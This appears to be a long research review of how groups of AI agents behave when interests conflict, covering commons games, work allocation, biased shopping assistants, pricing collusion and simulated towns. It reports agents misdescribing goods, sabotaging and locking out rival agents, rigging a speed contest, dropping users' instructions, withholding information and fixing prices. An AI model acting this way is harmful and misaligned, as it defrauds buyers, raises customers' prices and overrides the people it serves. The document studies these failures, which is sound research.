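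The extra profit depended on how the simulation handled inspections. When buyers inspected an item at a meeting, the software showed them the quality recorded in the listing, so they could not discover a false description. Wang and colleagues recalculated the earnings, assuming that a real inspection would have revealed the problem and the buyer would have refused to pay. The exploitative agents then earned $18.18 a week and the others $17.65, a difference of only about 50 cents. Under the exploitative instructions, 14 sales of missing or misdescribed items still went through, all of them shipments that buyers had confirmed without an inspection.

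## What do agents do when their interests conflict?

In BazaarBench, the sellers that promised one item to two buyers broke the market's rules to earn more for their users. The interests of an agent's user can conflict with a rule, as they did here, or with the interests of the company that built the agent or pays for it. Agents can also conflict with one another. Many may want a share of the same resource, such as the fish in a lake or time on a server. Or several may have incompatible instructions about one object, such as a program that one user wants in Rust and another wants in TypeScript.

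What counts as a good outcome depends on the kind of conflict. Agents that share a lake can divide the fish so that each gets some, but if each is told to write their shared program in a different language, they can't follow everyone's instructions. An agent with divided loyalties may not be competing with another agent, and its user may never learn that there was a conflict.

### Five agents and a lake

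Suppose a lake can hold 100 tons of fish. Five agents fish it every month, and the fish they leave then double, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the agents can continue forever. If each takes 12 tons, the lake holds 80 tons at the start of the second month and 40 at the start of the third. The agents then try to take 60 tons and catch all the fish that are left.

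| Total catch per month | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tons (all take 10) | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 51 tons (one takes 11) | 100 | 98 | 94 | 86 | 70 | 38, then empty |
| 60 tons (all take 12) | 100 | 80 | 40, then empty | – | – | – |

The shortfall more than doubles every month, so one agent's extra ton is enough to empty the lake in half a year. The agent still has a short-term incentive to take it, because it gains a full ton now and, if the agents share the fish equally, bears only 0.4 tons of the two-ton loss next month. The others bear the remaining 1.6 tons. But the loss keeps growing unless somebody cuts back, so even a selfish agent has a reason for restraint if it plans a year ahead.

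*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) turned this lake into a test called GovSim, and added a pasture and a polluted river that use the same arithmetic. In each run, all five agents used the same model. Each month they chose their catches privately, then saw what the others had taken and discussed it. A run succeeded if the resource lasted 12 months. Eight of the 13 models in the main results failed all 15 of their runs. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded in eight of 15.

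Some of these failures were probably due to poor arithmetic. When the researchers asked models how much to harvest without any discussion, even the best chose a sustainable amount only about 30% of the time. Models that did better on such questions also kept the resource going for longer. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much added four months to the average run. The reminder also stated the sustainable limit, so the agents no longer had to work it out, but Piatti and colleagues attribute the improvement to the moral question "What if everybody does that?"

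Discussion also reduced overuse, which rose by 22% without it. But the agreements were fragile. In one test, four GPT-4o agents fished together for three months before a fifth agent joined with the goal of maximising its own profit. The number of successful runs fell from eight out of 15 to five.

### Hunger and unequal power

Those models are now old, and other groups have since repeated GovSim in other languages and added ways to punish overfishing. Newer models generally do better, but their results vary widely. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) used the same lake, but each agent needed seven tons a round to avoid being permanently removed from the game. The group therefore needed 35 tons a round and could safely take 50. Across eight models with five runs each, the lake lasted all 12 rounds in 29 of the 40 runs, but every agent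 survived in only 21 of them.

No GPT-5.4 Mini agent ever starved, and the figures are consistent with every agent catching exactly seven tons every round. Claude Haiku 4.5 agents ruined the lake in every run, after 2.6 rounds on average. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished and the lake always survived, but on average only 1.6 of the five agents survived. GovSim would have scored these Mistral runs as successes. They resemble the games of Downes and colleagues in which Claude agents went bankrupt because they took too little from a store that was in no danger.

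Rehm also ran a version in which the lake shrank until it could sustain a catch of only 28 tons, too little for five agents. At least one agent died in every run, and the lake survived in only eight of 40. GPT-5.4 Mini, which had been perfect before, lost the lake after exactly seven rounds in every run, apparently because its agents kept catching about as much as they needed. Catching that much had looked like cooperation when the lake could sustain it.

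In another version, the agents could pass laws, including laws that removed a member from the group. An agent sometimes proposed a general rule for removals and then learned from a preview whom the rule would remove. Qwen 3.5 122B agents voted for their own proposals 85% of the time when the preview showed that somebody else would be removed, and 3% of the time when it showed that they would be. Seven of the eight models favoured themselves in this way. But when Rehm kept the law the same and changed one sentence of the framing, agents' approval of their own removal could go from 2.5% to 91%. Because one sentence could reverse it, the agents' self-interest looks more like a role they were playing than a stake in the outcome, as Downes and colleagues would expect.

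In both studies the agents had equal power over the lake. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) gave four agents a pool of $120 that also doubled after each round, and in some games let one agent choose last, after seeing what the others had taken. This agent was either a boss, who could take up to $30 like everyone else, or a king, who could take everything that was left. In the last version, the king also told the others the size of the pool and could lie about it. The table shows how often the pool lasted 12 rounds, based on five runs for each figure.

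| Model running all four agents | Four equals | One boss | One king | King who announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results in the column for equals look far better than GovSim's, but agents in Borah's game also gave up much less by holding back. They received a payment each round for whatever they left in the pool. Taking $3 out earned an agent $1 and reduced its share of that payment by 75 cents, so it gained only 25 cents. In GovSim, a fish left in the lake was worth nothing until somebody caught it. The fall from left to right is more informative than the comparison with GovSim, because the payments stayed the same and only the distribution of power changed.

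Larger groups make selfishness more rewarding. In one game from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), each agent can keep one unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles the money and divides it equally. A contributor gets back half a unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. The researchers had three models write strategies, some for selfish users and some for public-spirited ones, and then simulated users who tended to copy whoever was earning more. In the larger groups, selfish strategies took over and everyone ended up with little. The copying is an assumption, and real users may not know what other people's agents earn, or may stay with an agent out of habit.

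### Nine agents and two servers

Agents can interfere with each other even when none of them gains by it. In *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), four agents shared a reserve of electricity, and each needed only to keep its own supply running. They overused the reserve, which the study describes as self-defeating because each agent's supply depended on it.

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, examined a simpler case with two simulated servers. In the last round, nine agents had one job each and could not see one another's choices. Server A could process six jobs and server B two. An out-of-date report still listed A as unavailable, but every agent also saw a record showing that A had just completed a job. If *m* agents chose A and *b* chose B, the number of completed jobs was

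C = min(*m*, 6) + min(*b*, 2)

The nine agents could complete at most eight jobs, for instance with seven agents at A and two at B. With four of the five models, nearly every agent chose A, so the group completed about six jobs and B stood idle. All the agents had correct information and acted on it, but the crowding benefited none of them. With eight others at A, the ninth agent had a six-in-nine chance of success there and would have been certain to succeed at B. If each agent had chosen A with a probability of 0.74, the group would have completed 7.4 jobs on average. The fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, sent most of its agents to B, the smaller server, and completed only 4.9.

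Telling the agents how many rivals they had did not solve the problem, and Claude Haiku 5.5 agents still all chose A. Two models improved when each agent received a random number with no explanation of its purpose.

| Average jobs completed, out of 8 | No number | Same number for all nine | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

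Ezaki and colleagues used the same set of numbers in the last two columns and changed only which agent received which number, so the improvement must come from differences within the group. The numbers had little effect on Haiku 5.5 and another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna.

Anthropic saw a more extreme failure when it asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. The agents had no other way to coordinate, so they wrote programs that asked for access 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Anthropic attributes the failure to the agents' similarity, and the server experiment partly supports this. But an agent that asks more often than its rivals probably gets more jobs through, just as a booking assistant that grabs more tables does better than one that holds back. Giving the agents different numbers would not remove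 that incentive. Anthropic does not say how many jobs the system could have accepted, so it is also unclear how much work the flood of requests prevented.

### Letting a model share out the work

One way to avoid a scramble for a resource is to have somebody allocate it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, gave this job to 20 models. In each of 63 cases, the allocator distributed 50 questions among 12 smaller models of very different ability. Receiving a question counted as a benefit, like being offered a day's work. After every attempt, the allocator received feedback on how equally it had shared the work and how many correct answers the group had produced relative to its costs. Unlike the elected leaders in Zhang and Shang's worlds, the allocator could not give itself work.

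The researchers scored each case by multiplying equality by efficiency, then averaged the scores. Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each recipient received.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
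| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
| Rule: whoever has been most efficient | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |

Fifteen of the 20 models scored lower than random choice, and none matched either of the simple rules. No model's efficiency exceeded 70, while a rule based only on efficiency reached 122. Most models sacrificed a great deal of equality for little efficiency. Given these results in the table, it is hard to accept Shi and colleagues' conclusion that models put efficiency before equality, a finding for which Lee and colleagues cite the study.

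A better explanation is the study's finding that some of the strongest chatbots kept relying on public ratings of each recipient's general ability, which the allocators had from the start, even after seeing how the recipients actually performed. Threatening the allocators with penalties for inequality, or offering them rewards for equality, raised equality by 0.08 on average but reduced efficiency.

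### One program in three languages

In an Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, a conflict that no allocation could resolve. The copies did not know about one another at first. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they sabotaged one another and locked each other out. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use.

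Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a resolution. Some runs never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though some of those truces followed a lockout. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled.

Even when agents reach a truce, some users may not get what they wanted. In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents agreed to test the speed of their programs and let the fastest language win. The agent working in Rust looked for tests that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' instructions, though no user had agreed to a contest. In many other truces, the agents explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. This was better, because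 only the users could say which instruction mattered most.

The three agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to make peace. A proposal that seems fair to one copy will probably seem fair to the others. Agents from rival companies, with different habits, might find it harder to agree.

### Whose assistant is it?

A shopping assistant on a retailer's website talks to the customer but works for the retailer. If the retailer earns more from one product than another, the assistant has to favour either the retailer or the customer, and the customer sees only the recommendation.

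*Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four earlier experiments on this conflict with 12 models. A 30-token request from the user (about two dozen words) removed the bias towards sponsored products in every model, except when those products could harm the buyer. The study singles out this exception as the case that matters for policy. The models were evidently able to compare products fairly but did not do so until asked, so the remedy protects only customers who suspect they need it.

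*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) examines whether people suspect that an assistant's advice is biased. Participants chose an e-book from a real catalogue, using either a chat assistant or a search page, and some of the assistants had instructions to persuade. Afterwards, the researchers asked them whether they had noticed any bias and which books it had favoured. The researchers could therefore distinguish participants who noticed the persuasion from those who chose a promoted book and thought the advice was neutral.

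The bias may also lie in the questions an assistant asks. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) considers a platform that asks customers about whatever its favoured product does best. Suppose a shopper cares most about how easily a laptop can be repaired, but the assistant asks only whether they prefer long battery life or a large screen. The assistant then recommends the laptop that best fits the shopper's truthful answer. The shopper ends up with the wrong laptop even though nobody has tampered with the ranking. A comparison table would help only if it covered ease of repair.

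That study changes the questions while hiding all sponsorship information from the system that makes the final recommendation. Its shoppers are simulated, so it can show that the method works but not how much real customers lose. It also includes cases where the sponsored product is the best choice, because steering customers towards a product they would have wanted anyway does them no harm.

These experiments involve a single assistant and a single customer. In a market where both sides use agents, the customer's agent could ask about repairs unprompted, but a sponsor could also be paying it to favour a particular seller. Project Deal avoided this conflict of interest because each agent represented one person and had no sponsor.

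### Do more capable models handle conflict better?

GovSim and the three-language experiment suggest that more capable models cooperate better. Larger models kept the lake stocked for longer, and Mythos 5 made peace far more often than the older Claude models did. But GPT-5 came last at sharing out work and, when one agent was king, lost a pool that GPT-4o preserved. Greed does not explain this well, since the four GPT-5 agents earned only $185 in total before the pool collapsed, compared with $953 for GPT-4o over the full 12 rounds.

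Yadav and colleagues compared eight models' scores on a public chatbot ranking with the revenue their agents earned as a group. The correlation was 0.16, too weak to distinguish from zero with so few models. To find out why o3 did so badly, they automated half of the exchange. o3 reached 95% of the best possible result when software answered every request for information, but 15% when software made the requests and o3 answered them. They conclude that o3 was competent but withheld information. In their private reasoning, agents on weakly performing models often explicitly decided to withhold it.

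The weaker o3-mini's result complicates this reading, because it also managed only 17% when software made the requests, although it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. The large number of automatic requests may itself have changed how the models behaved. The agents also lost nothing by sharing in this game, so they had no real conflict of interest.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested models in social dilemmas where an agent gains by defecting. Every modern model defected throughout, regardless of its size or whether it reasoned before answering. When the researchers added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile, the results varied, and Google's Gemini 3 models did best overall. More capable agents may therefore be better at finding a cooperative solution where the rules allow one, but no more likely to cooperate where they gain by defecting. This would also explain the GovSim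 results, where restraint was in each agent's long-term interest but the weaker models could not work that out. It does not explain why GPT-5 failed as king, since a king also loses by emptying the pool early.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, argues that whether more sophisticated agents share a resource better or worse than simple ones depends on how scarce it is. Seven agents repeatedly decided whether to try for a limited number of places, such as charging points for cars. Agents that differed from one another and learned from experience overloaded the resource more than the simplest agents when there were places for fewer than about half of them, and less when there were more. All the models were tiny by current standards. Johnson had also given the simplest agents a good rule to follow. With two places for seven agents, each tried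 with a probability of two in seven, so their success under scarcity is better evidence that the rule works than that less intelligence helps. Johnson mentions that larger commercial models did worse than small ones in a separate test of the same game by Mori and colleagues, but gives no figures.

The more capable models did not do consistently better in the server experiment either. Agents running GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned before choosing but still crowded onto server A, as did agents running the smaller Haiku 5.5. Sol's agents spread out once they had different numbers, but so did those of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small model that did very little reasoning.

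## Do pricing agents collude without being told to?

Cooperation among agents that share a lake benefits everyone who depends on the fish, but if the pricing agents of rival shops cooperate, customers may pay higher prices. A company that tells its agent only to earn a profit might end up in a price-fixing scheme it never asked for. Researchers have tested this with simulated sellers, and the results depend heavily on what the agents can see, whether they can talk to each other, and a few words in their instructions.

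### Why undercutting pays, and when it stops paying

Suppose three sellers buy the same product for 10 and sell it to 90 customers. Each customer wants one unit, will pay up to 20 and buys from the cheapest seller. Sellers with the same price share the customers equally. Economists call this the Bertrand game. If all three charge 20, each sells 30 units and earns 300. A seller that drops its price to 19.99 gets all 90 customers and earns about 899. The others can reply with 19.98, and the cuts continue until the price reaches cost, or a cent above it, where a seller gains nothing by going lower. If the game is played only once, even two sellers are enough to push the price down to about 10.

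If the game is repeated, a high price can last, just as restraint could between the two booking assistants. Suppose every seller charges 20 but will charge 10 for ever once anyone undercuts. Let *n* be the number of sellers, *M* the profit of the whole market at the high price (900 here), and δ the value a seller places on a unit of profit in the next round compared with one in this round. A seller that sticks to the high price earns *M*/*n* in every round, which is worth (*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ) in total. Undercutting earns almost all of *M* once and nothing afterwards. The high price therefore holds if

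(*M*/*n*)/(1 − δ) ≥ *M*, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Two sellers need a δ of at least 0.5 to sustain collusion, three need 0.67 and eight need 0.875. Larger cartels are harder to sustain because each member's share shrinks, while a seller that undercuts still wins the whole market. The condition doesn't depend on *M*, so a price of 20 is no harder to sustain than a price of 12.

The condition shows that high prices can last but doesn't guarantee them, because charging 10 in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Only experiments can show which outcome a particular kind of agent will reach.

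### High prices without a word

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that pricing algorithms could learn by trial and error to keep prices high. The algorithms used Q-learning, trying out prices and keeping a running estimate of the long-run profit from each. They punished a rival's price cut for several rounds before letting prices recover (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, 2024). But they needed long and costly training, and competitors could exploit them, so it was unclear whether companies would use them.

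Learning by trial and error does not always lead to high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had seven learning algorithms play the Bertrand game in pairs for ten million rounds. Of the 21 pairings without the UCB algorithm, 20 ended close to the competitive price. Competition was weaker in Calvano's market, where the products differed slightly and a seller with a higher price lost only some of its customers.

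Fish and colleagues tested language models in Calvano's market. A unit costs each seller 1. The competitive price (the equilibrium for two sellers in a single round) is 1.47. A monopolist that owned both sellers would charge 1.92. Two agents running on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. They saw both sellers' past prices and their own sales and profits, and they could leave notes for themselves. They did not know how demand worked and could not send messages.

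All the agents had instructions to maximise long-run profit, but the instructions had two different endings. One warned against actions that undermine profitability. The other encouraged aggressive experiments and mentioned that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Across 21 runs of each version, prices were above the competitive level with both, but the warning about profitability led to clearly higher prices and brought profits close to those of a monopoly. With the ending that mentioned undercutting, the average price was 1.69, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents with either version already said yes when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so the remark about undercutting gave them no new information.

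In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit wording, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The average price was 1.79, and profits were 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level, so the tendency to price above the competitive level had persisted through two years of progress in models.

The agents' notes suggest one reason for the high prices. Some mentioned the danger of a price war, usually as something to avoid. To test whether such notes affected prices, the researchers rewound finished runs, replaced an agent's notes with a warning about price wars, and let it choose again. The warning raised prices by 0.039 on average, while notes that recommended undercutting lowered them by 0.038. Both effects are small compared with the gap of 0.45 between the competitive price and the monopoly price.

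Retaliation was also mild. When a rival's price was lower by 1, the agent's own next price was lower by about 0.10 with the profit wording and about 0.02 with the undercutting wording. This is far weaker than punishing a rival forever. The agents may have kept prices high more out of caution than to enforce anything.

### Leaving each other a market

Sellers can also avoid competing by specialising in different products. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024) gave two agents two products to sell for 50 rounds. The agents chose quantities, and the price of each product was 100 minus half the total quantity of that product on sale. In the main version, one agent could make product A for 40 and product B for 50, and the other agent's costs were reversed. These numbers can be used to calculate what each agent would gain by selling only the product that costs it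 less to make.

| | Both agents sell both products | Each sells only its cheaper product |
|---|---|---|
| Price of each product | 63.33 | 70 |
| Profit per agent and round | 1,444 | 1,800 |
| Buyers' surplus | 100% | 67% |

In a typical run with GPT-4.1, each agent ended up with one market to itself. Buyers' surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay and what they paid, fell to 73% of the competitive level. Neither agent returned to the market it had left, although doing so would have added about 200 to its profit for a round.

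Part of this has an innocent explanation, since it makes sense for each agent to specialise in what it produces most cheaply. But the agents still divided the market in another run, where costs of 49 and 50 left almost nothing to gain from specialising. Lin and colleagues tested six models, each paired with itself. Many divided the markets, but only a few also restricted production enough to harm buyers.

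### Cartels by message

Agents that can message their rivals can agree on prices instead of guessing what the rivals will do. *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested models from 2025 in an auction where three buyers and three sellers traded for eight rounds and had an optional chat channel. The instructions did not suggest any use for the channel. Sellers used it to agree on minimum prices and take turns winning the best trades. They sometimes also arranged prices privately with a buyer.

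OpenAI's o3 then read the records and scored each agent's conduct for illegality from 0 to 10. xAI's Grok 4 received a score of 7 or more in 75% of its games, DeepSeek R1 in 71%, Claude Opus 4 in 36% and GPT-4o in 23%. Different models could play in the same game. In what appears to be a single game, Grok 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro both promoted a schedule for taking turns.

These scores measure what the agents tried to do, not how much more anyone paid. o3 was also one of the models tested. The instructions told each agent that it was purely an execution algorithm and that another system handled risk checks, so an agent could have concluded that it wasn't responsible for legality.

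Similar behaviour has appeared in Vending-Bench, a simulation in which agents run vending machines. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported on Claude Opus 4.6 in this simulation. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the model proposed common prices to rival agents and later noted that "my pricing coordination worked".

In August 2026 Anthropic published results from a Bertrand game with three to eight agents. Each agent tried to maximise its own profit and paid a wholesale price of 10. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One had argued in round 1 that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings.

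Anthropic describes both outcomes as collusion. Agreeing on minimum prices plainly is collusion, but matching prices alone do not prove it, because sellers competing as hard as possible would also all charge the same price, about 10. The case for collusion depends on how far above 10 the matching prices were, and the report of the experiment gives no price levels. Copies of one model also tend to choose alike, so the agents could have arrived at the same price without responding to each other.

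### How much it takes to break up a cartel

Most of these experiments pair identical agents, but competing shops are unlikely to use identical agents in practice. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) made the two sellers differ in one respect at a time. They reused Calvano's market, with agents running on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and ran each comparison ten times for up to 1,000 rounds. They prompted patient agents to use a δ of 0.95 and impatient ones to care only about the current round.

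| The two sellers | Average price above 1.47 |
|---|---|
| Both patient | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| Only one sees the other's past prices | 7% |
| Language model against Q-learning that keeps learning | 8% |
| Language model against Q-learning that has stopped learning | 2% |
| Larger and smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The effect of hidden prices fits the theory. A threat to punish undercutting works only if the rival notices the undercutting. In the Bertrand game with two sellers, the lowest discount factor δ that sustains a high price is 1/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the chance that the rival notices. If ρ falls from 1 to 0.5, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.67.

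Pairing models of different sizes made little difference, as the larger model settled on a high price and the smaller one gradually followed. A language model and a Q-learning algorithm never settled on a common price. The language-model agents wrote about stability and cooperation in their private reasoning, but the Q-learning algorithm did not respond to their steady prices. Some evidence from real markets suggests that similar methods help sellers. As Keppo and colleagues note, Assad and colleagues found that pricing algorithms raised the profit margins of German petrol stations only where all the local competitors had adopted them.

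The study also compares every market with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, although the competitive price falls as more sellers compete. That benchmark is too high for the five-seller market, where the study reports that collusion fails to emerge and the price ended only 3% above 1.47. The last three columns below come from applying the study's demand formula to each number of sellers.

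| Patient sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price above competitive level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 22% |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 46% |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 23% |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 15% |

Measured this way, three sellers reached the full monopoly price and five still charged about 15% above the competitive price. The figure for five is on the low side because it uses the lowest of their prices in the last round. Impatience cannot explain why collusion weakened with more sellers, since a discount factor δ of 0.95 would sustain a cartel of 20 sellers in the Bertrand game. A likelier reason is that a larger group finds it harder to settle on one price. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) also found prices above the competitive level among five GPT-4 firms that chose quantities, though in only three runs.

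### A sentence in the prompt

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated Fish and colleagues' experiment with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Over seven runs per wording, the average price was 1.73 with the profit wording and 1.40 with the undercutting wording. The competitive price is 1.47, so switching between two harmless-looking instructions moved the average price from above the competitive level to below it.

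Garra then tried three ways to bring down the higher price. A warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market reduced it to 1.58. Deducting penalties for overcharging from the agents' profits, without telling them why, reduced it to 1.51. Adding a third seller with random prices around 1.47 reduced it to 1.33, below the competitive price for that market. With seven runs each, the ranking of the three remedies is uncertain, but all of them lowered the price.

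An explicit instruction can have a much larger effect. Keppo and colleagues told agents running on GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion, without explaining how. The price charged by two patient agents fell from 2.31 to 1.04. Neither price makes much business sense. At 2.31, far above the monopoly price, each seller earns only about 7% more than under competition, whereas a well-run cartel would earn 51% more. At 1.04, each seller gives up about nine tenths of the profit it would earn by competing normally. The agents seem to have simply charged a lot in one case and almost nothing in the other, without calculating what either price would earn.

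Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner is better than profit received later, which in theory should weaken a cartel. The average price was 1.69 with or without the instruction, and agents given the instruction mentioned price wars more often in their plans. A vague preference for early profit may not have been enough to change behaviour, whereas Keppo and colleagues told their impatient agents to ignore the future entirely.

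### What the agents can see

Prices also depend on the information an agent receives. Bichler and colleagues tested two set-ups in the Bertrand game with identical goods. In one, agents saw every past price, including their rival's, and set a new price each round. They kept prices so high that buyers received 15% of the gains from trade. In the other, agents saw a summary of their own results and chose, every 25 or 50 rounds, how likely they were to charge each of several prices. Their prices fell to near cost, and buyers received 95% of the gains.

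To find out which difference mattered, the researchers changed the features one by one in Calvano's market, with five runs each. When agents stated probabilities instead of a single price, prices stayed at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the agents' price and the competitive one. High prices therefore seem to depend much more on what the agents see than on how they answer.

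A platform that hid prices would not necessarily end collusion. In one run, an agent that saw only its own results faced a rival that kept returning to a high price. The agent learned from its sales that it could also charge a high price if it stayed slightly below the rival, and it earned 71% of the profit. Prices remained well above the competitive range. In two other runs, three agents that saw everything kept cutting and then restoring their prices, while four settled at the highest price allowed. One run of each is too little to show that a fourth seller makes collusion easier, and the larger study by Keppo and colleagues found the opposite.

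Companies may adopt such agents even where collusion is impossible. Against learning algorithms that were still exploring, the agents with summaries earned more than 70% of the profit over 2,000 rounds, mostly by undercutting their rivals' prices. Buyers benefited from the lower prices. However, if this success led more sellers to replace the slower algorithms with language models, those agents would increasingly face each other.

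### Buyers that never push back

These markets are all small. Most have two sellers, and none has more than eight. In the pricing games, a formula replaces the buyers. It reduces sales when prices rise, but it leaves out buyers' ability to haggle, postpone a purchase or persuade a new supplier to enter the market. Real sellers can also give secret discounts, which are harder for a rival to detect and punish than a cut in a listed price.

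These omissions probably make collusion look easier than it would be, but real buyers can also make it easier if they don't notice price cuts. In Microsoft's simulated marketplace, shopping assistants usually took the first offer they received. If many customers used such assistants, a price cut would win fewer sales, so sellers would have less reason to undercut each other. None of the pricing experiments described here includes such assistants.

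### When matching prices is legal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against price-fixing, prohibits agreements, and tacit collusion involves no agreement. In a talk with the same title as their paper, Fish, Shorrer and Gonczarowski (2025) quote Judge Richard Posner's remark that the section "does not require sellers to compete" and only forbids them to agree not to. Enforcers can still restrict the information that lets sellers match prices. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's 2026 settlement with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents, targeted the use of competitors' non-public data. The department also expects companies to understand their own pricing technology. Daniel Glad, a senior official in criminal antitrust enforcement, warned in a May 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that blaming the model "is not compliance".

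The minimum prices that Anthropic's agents agreed on in private therefore look much more like an offence than the matching on the public board, even if customers would pay the same in both cases. It is harder to say whether a deal between two agents counts as an agreement between their companies if nobody at either company knew about it. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* points out that it may be impossible to attribute intent in the traditional sense to an agent, and difficult even to tell whether the agents colluded openly or tacitly.

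## Do well-behaved agents make a safe population?

Two pricing agents that match each other's prices may both follow their instructions and break no law, yet their customers pay more. Most safety research still examines one agent at a time, which would be enough if groups of well-behaved agents also behaved well. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, using 12 tasks set in a business consultancy and a software team. Teams of agents served the business goals better than single agents did, but followed ethical standards less closely. Subagents working on a narrow part of a problem overlooked the ethical limits on the whole task, and well-behaved agents failed to correct misbehaving ones.

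*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reviews this and similar studies and points out that none of them established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. A fault that seems to arise in a group may already have been present in individual agents that nobody had tested for it. The most useful experiments therefore compare a model's behaviour alone, or among copies of itself, with its behaviour among different agents.

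### Five towns with the same rules

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) ran five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. In four of the towns, all ten agents ran on the same model, with a different model in each town. The fifth town mixed the four models. All five towns had the same roles, rules and starting conditions.

Each town had more than 40 locations and over 120 tools. Many tools worked only in a particular place; agents could vote only at the town hall, for example. Agents lost energy constantly and died if it ran out. Recharging cost credits. Every agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who voted on which of them deserved a grant. The rules banned theft, violence, arson, deception and hoarding, but the software still let agents punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings.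 Proposals passed if 70% of the agents supported them, and could change the constitution, redistribute credits or permanently remove an agent.

| Town | Alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes | New articles in the constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 332 on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | A moderate number, 55–85% in favour | 12 |
| Mixed | 3 | 352 | More than in any other town, with the most dissent | 15 |
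| GPT-5-mini | 0 (all dead within 7 days) | 2 | None | 0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 (all dead in about 4 days) | 183 | Few, mostly in favour | 0 |

The crime totals come from *EMERGENCE WORLD*, a summary by Emergence AI, the company where the researchers work. They are only a rough guide, because Akkil and colleagues' agent-by-agent figures for the mixed town add up to 237 crimes, not the summary's 352. Neither the company nor the researchers explain the difference in these sources.

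The GPT-5-mini town is the clearest example of a population that failed even though its agents were harmless. The agents broke almost no rules, so the town would score very well in a safety report that counted only violations. But they did not do what was necessary to survive, and they never voted on the two proposals they made.

The Claude town had no deaths and no crimes, but its voting results are harder to interpret. Akkil and colleagues regard approval above 85% as a sign of rubber-stamping. However, a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its author supported it, and the 58 proposals received an average of 5.7 votes each. If voting stopped at that point, some opponents may never have had the chance to vote.

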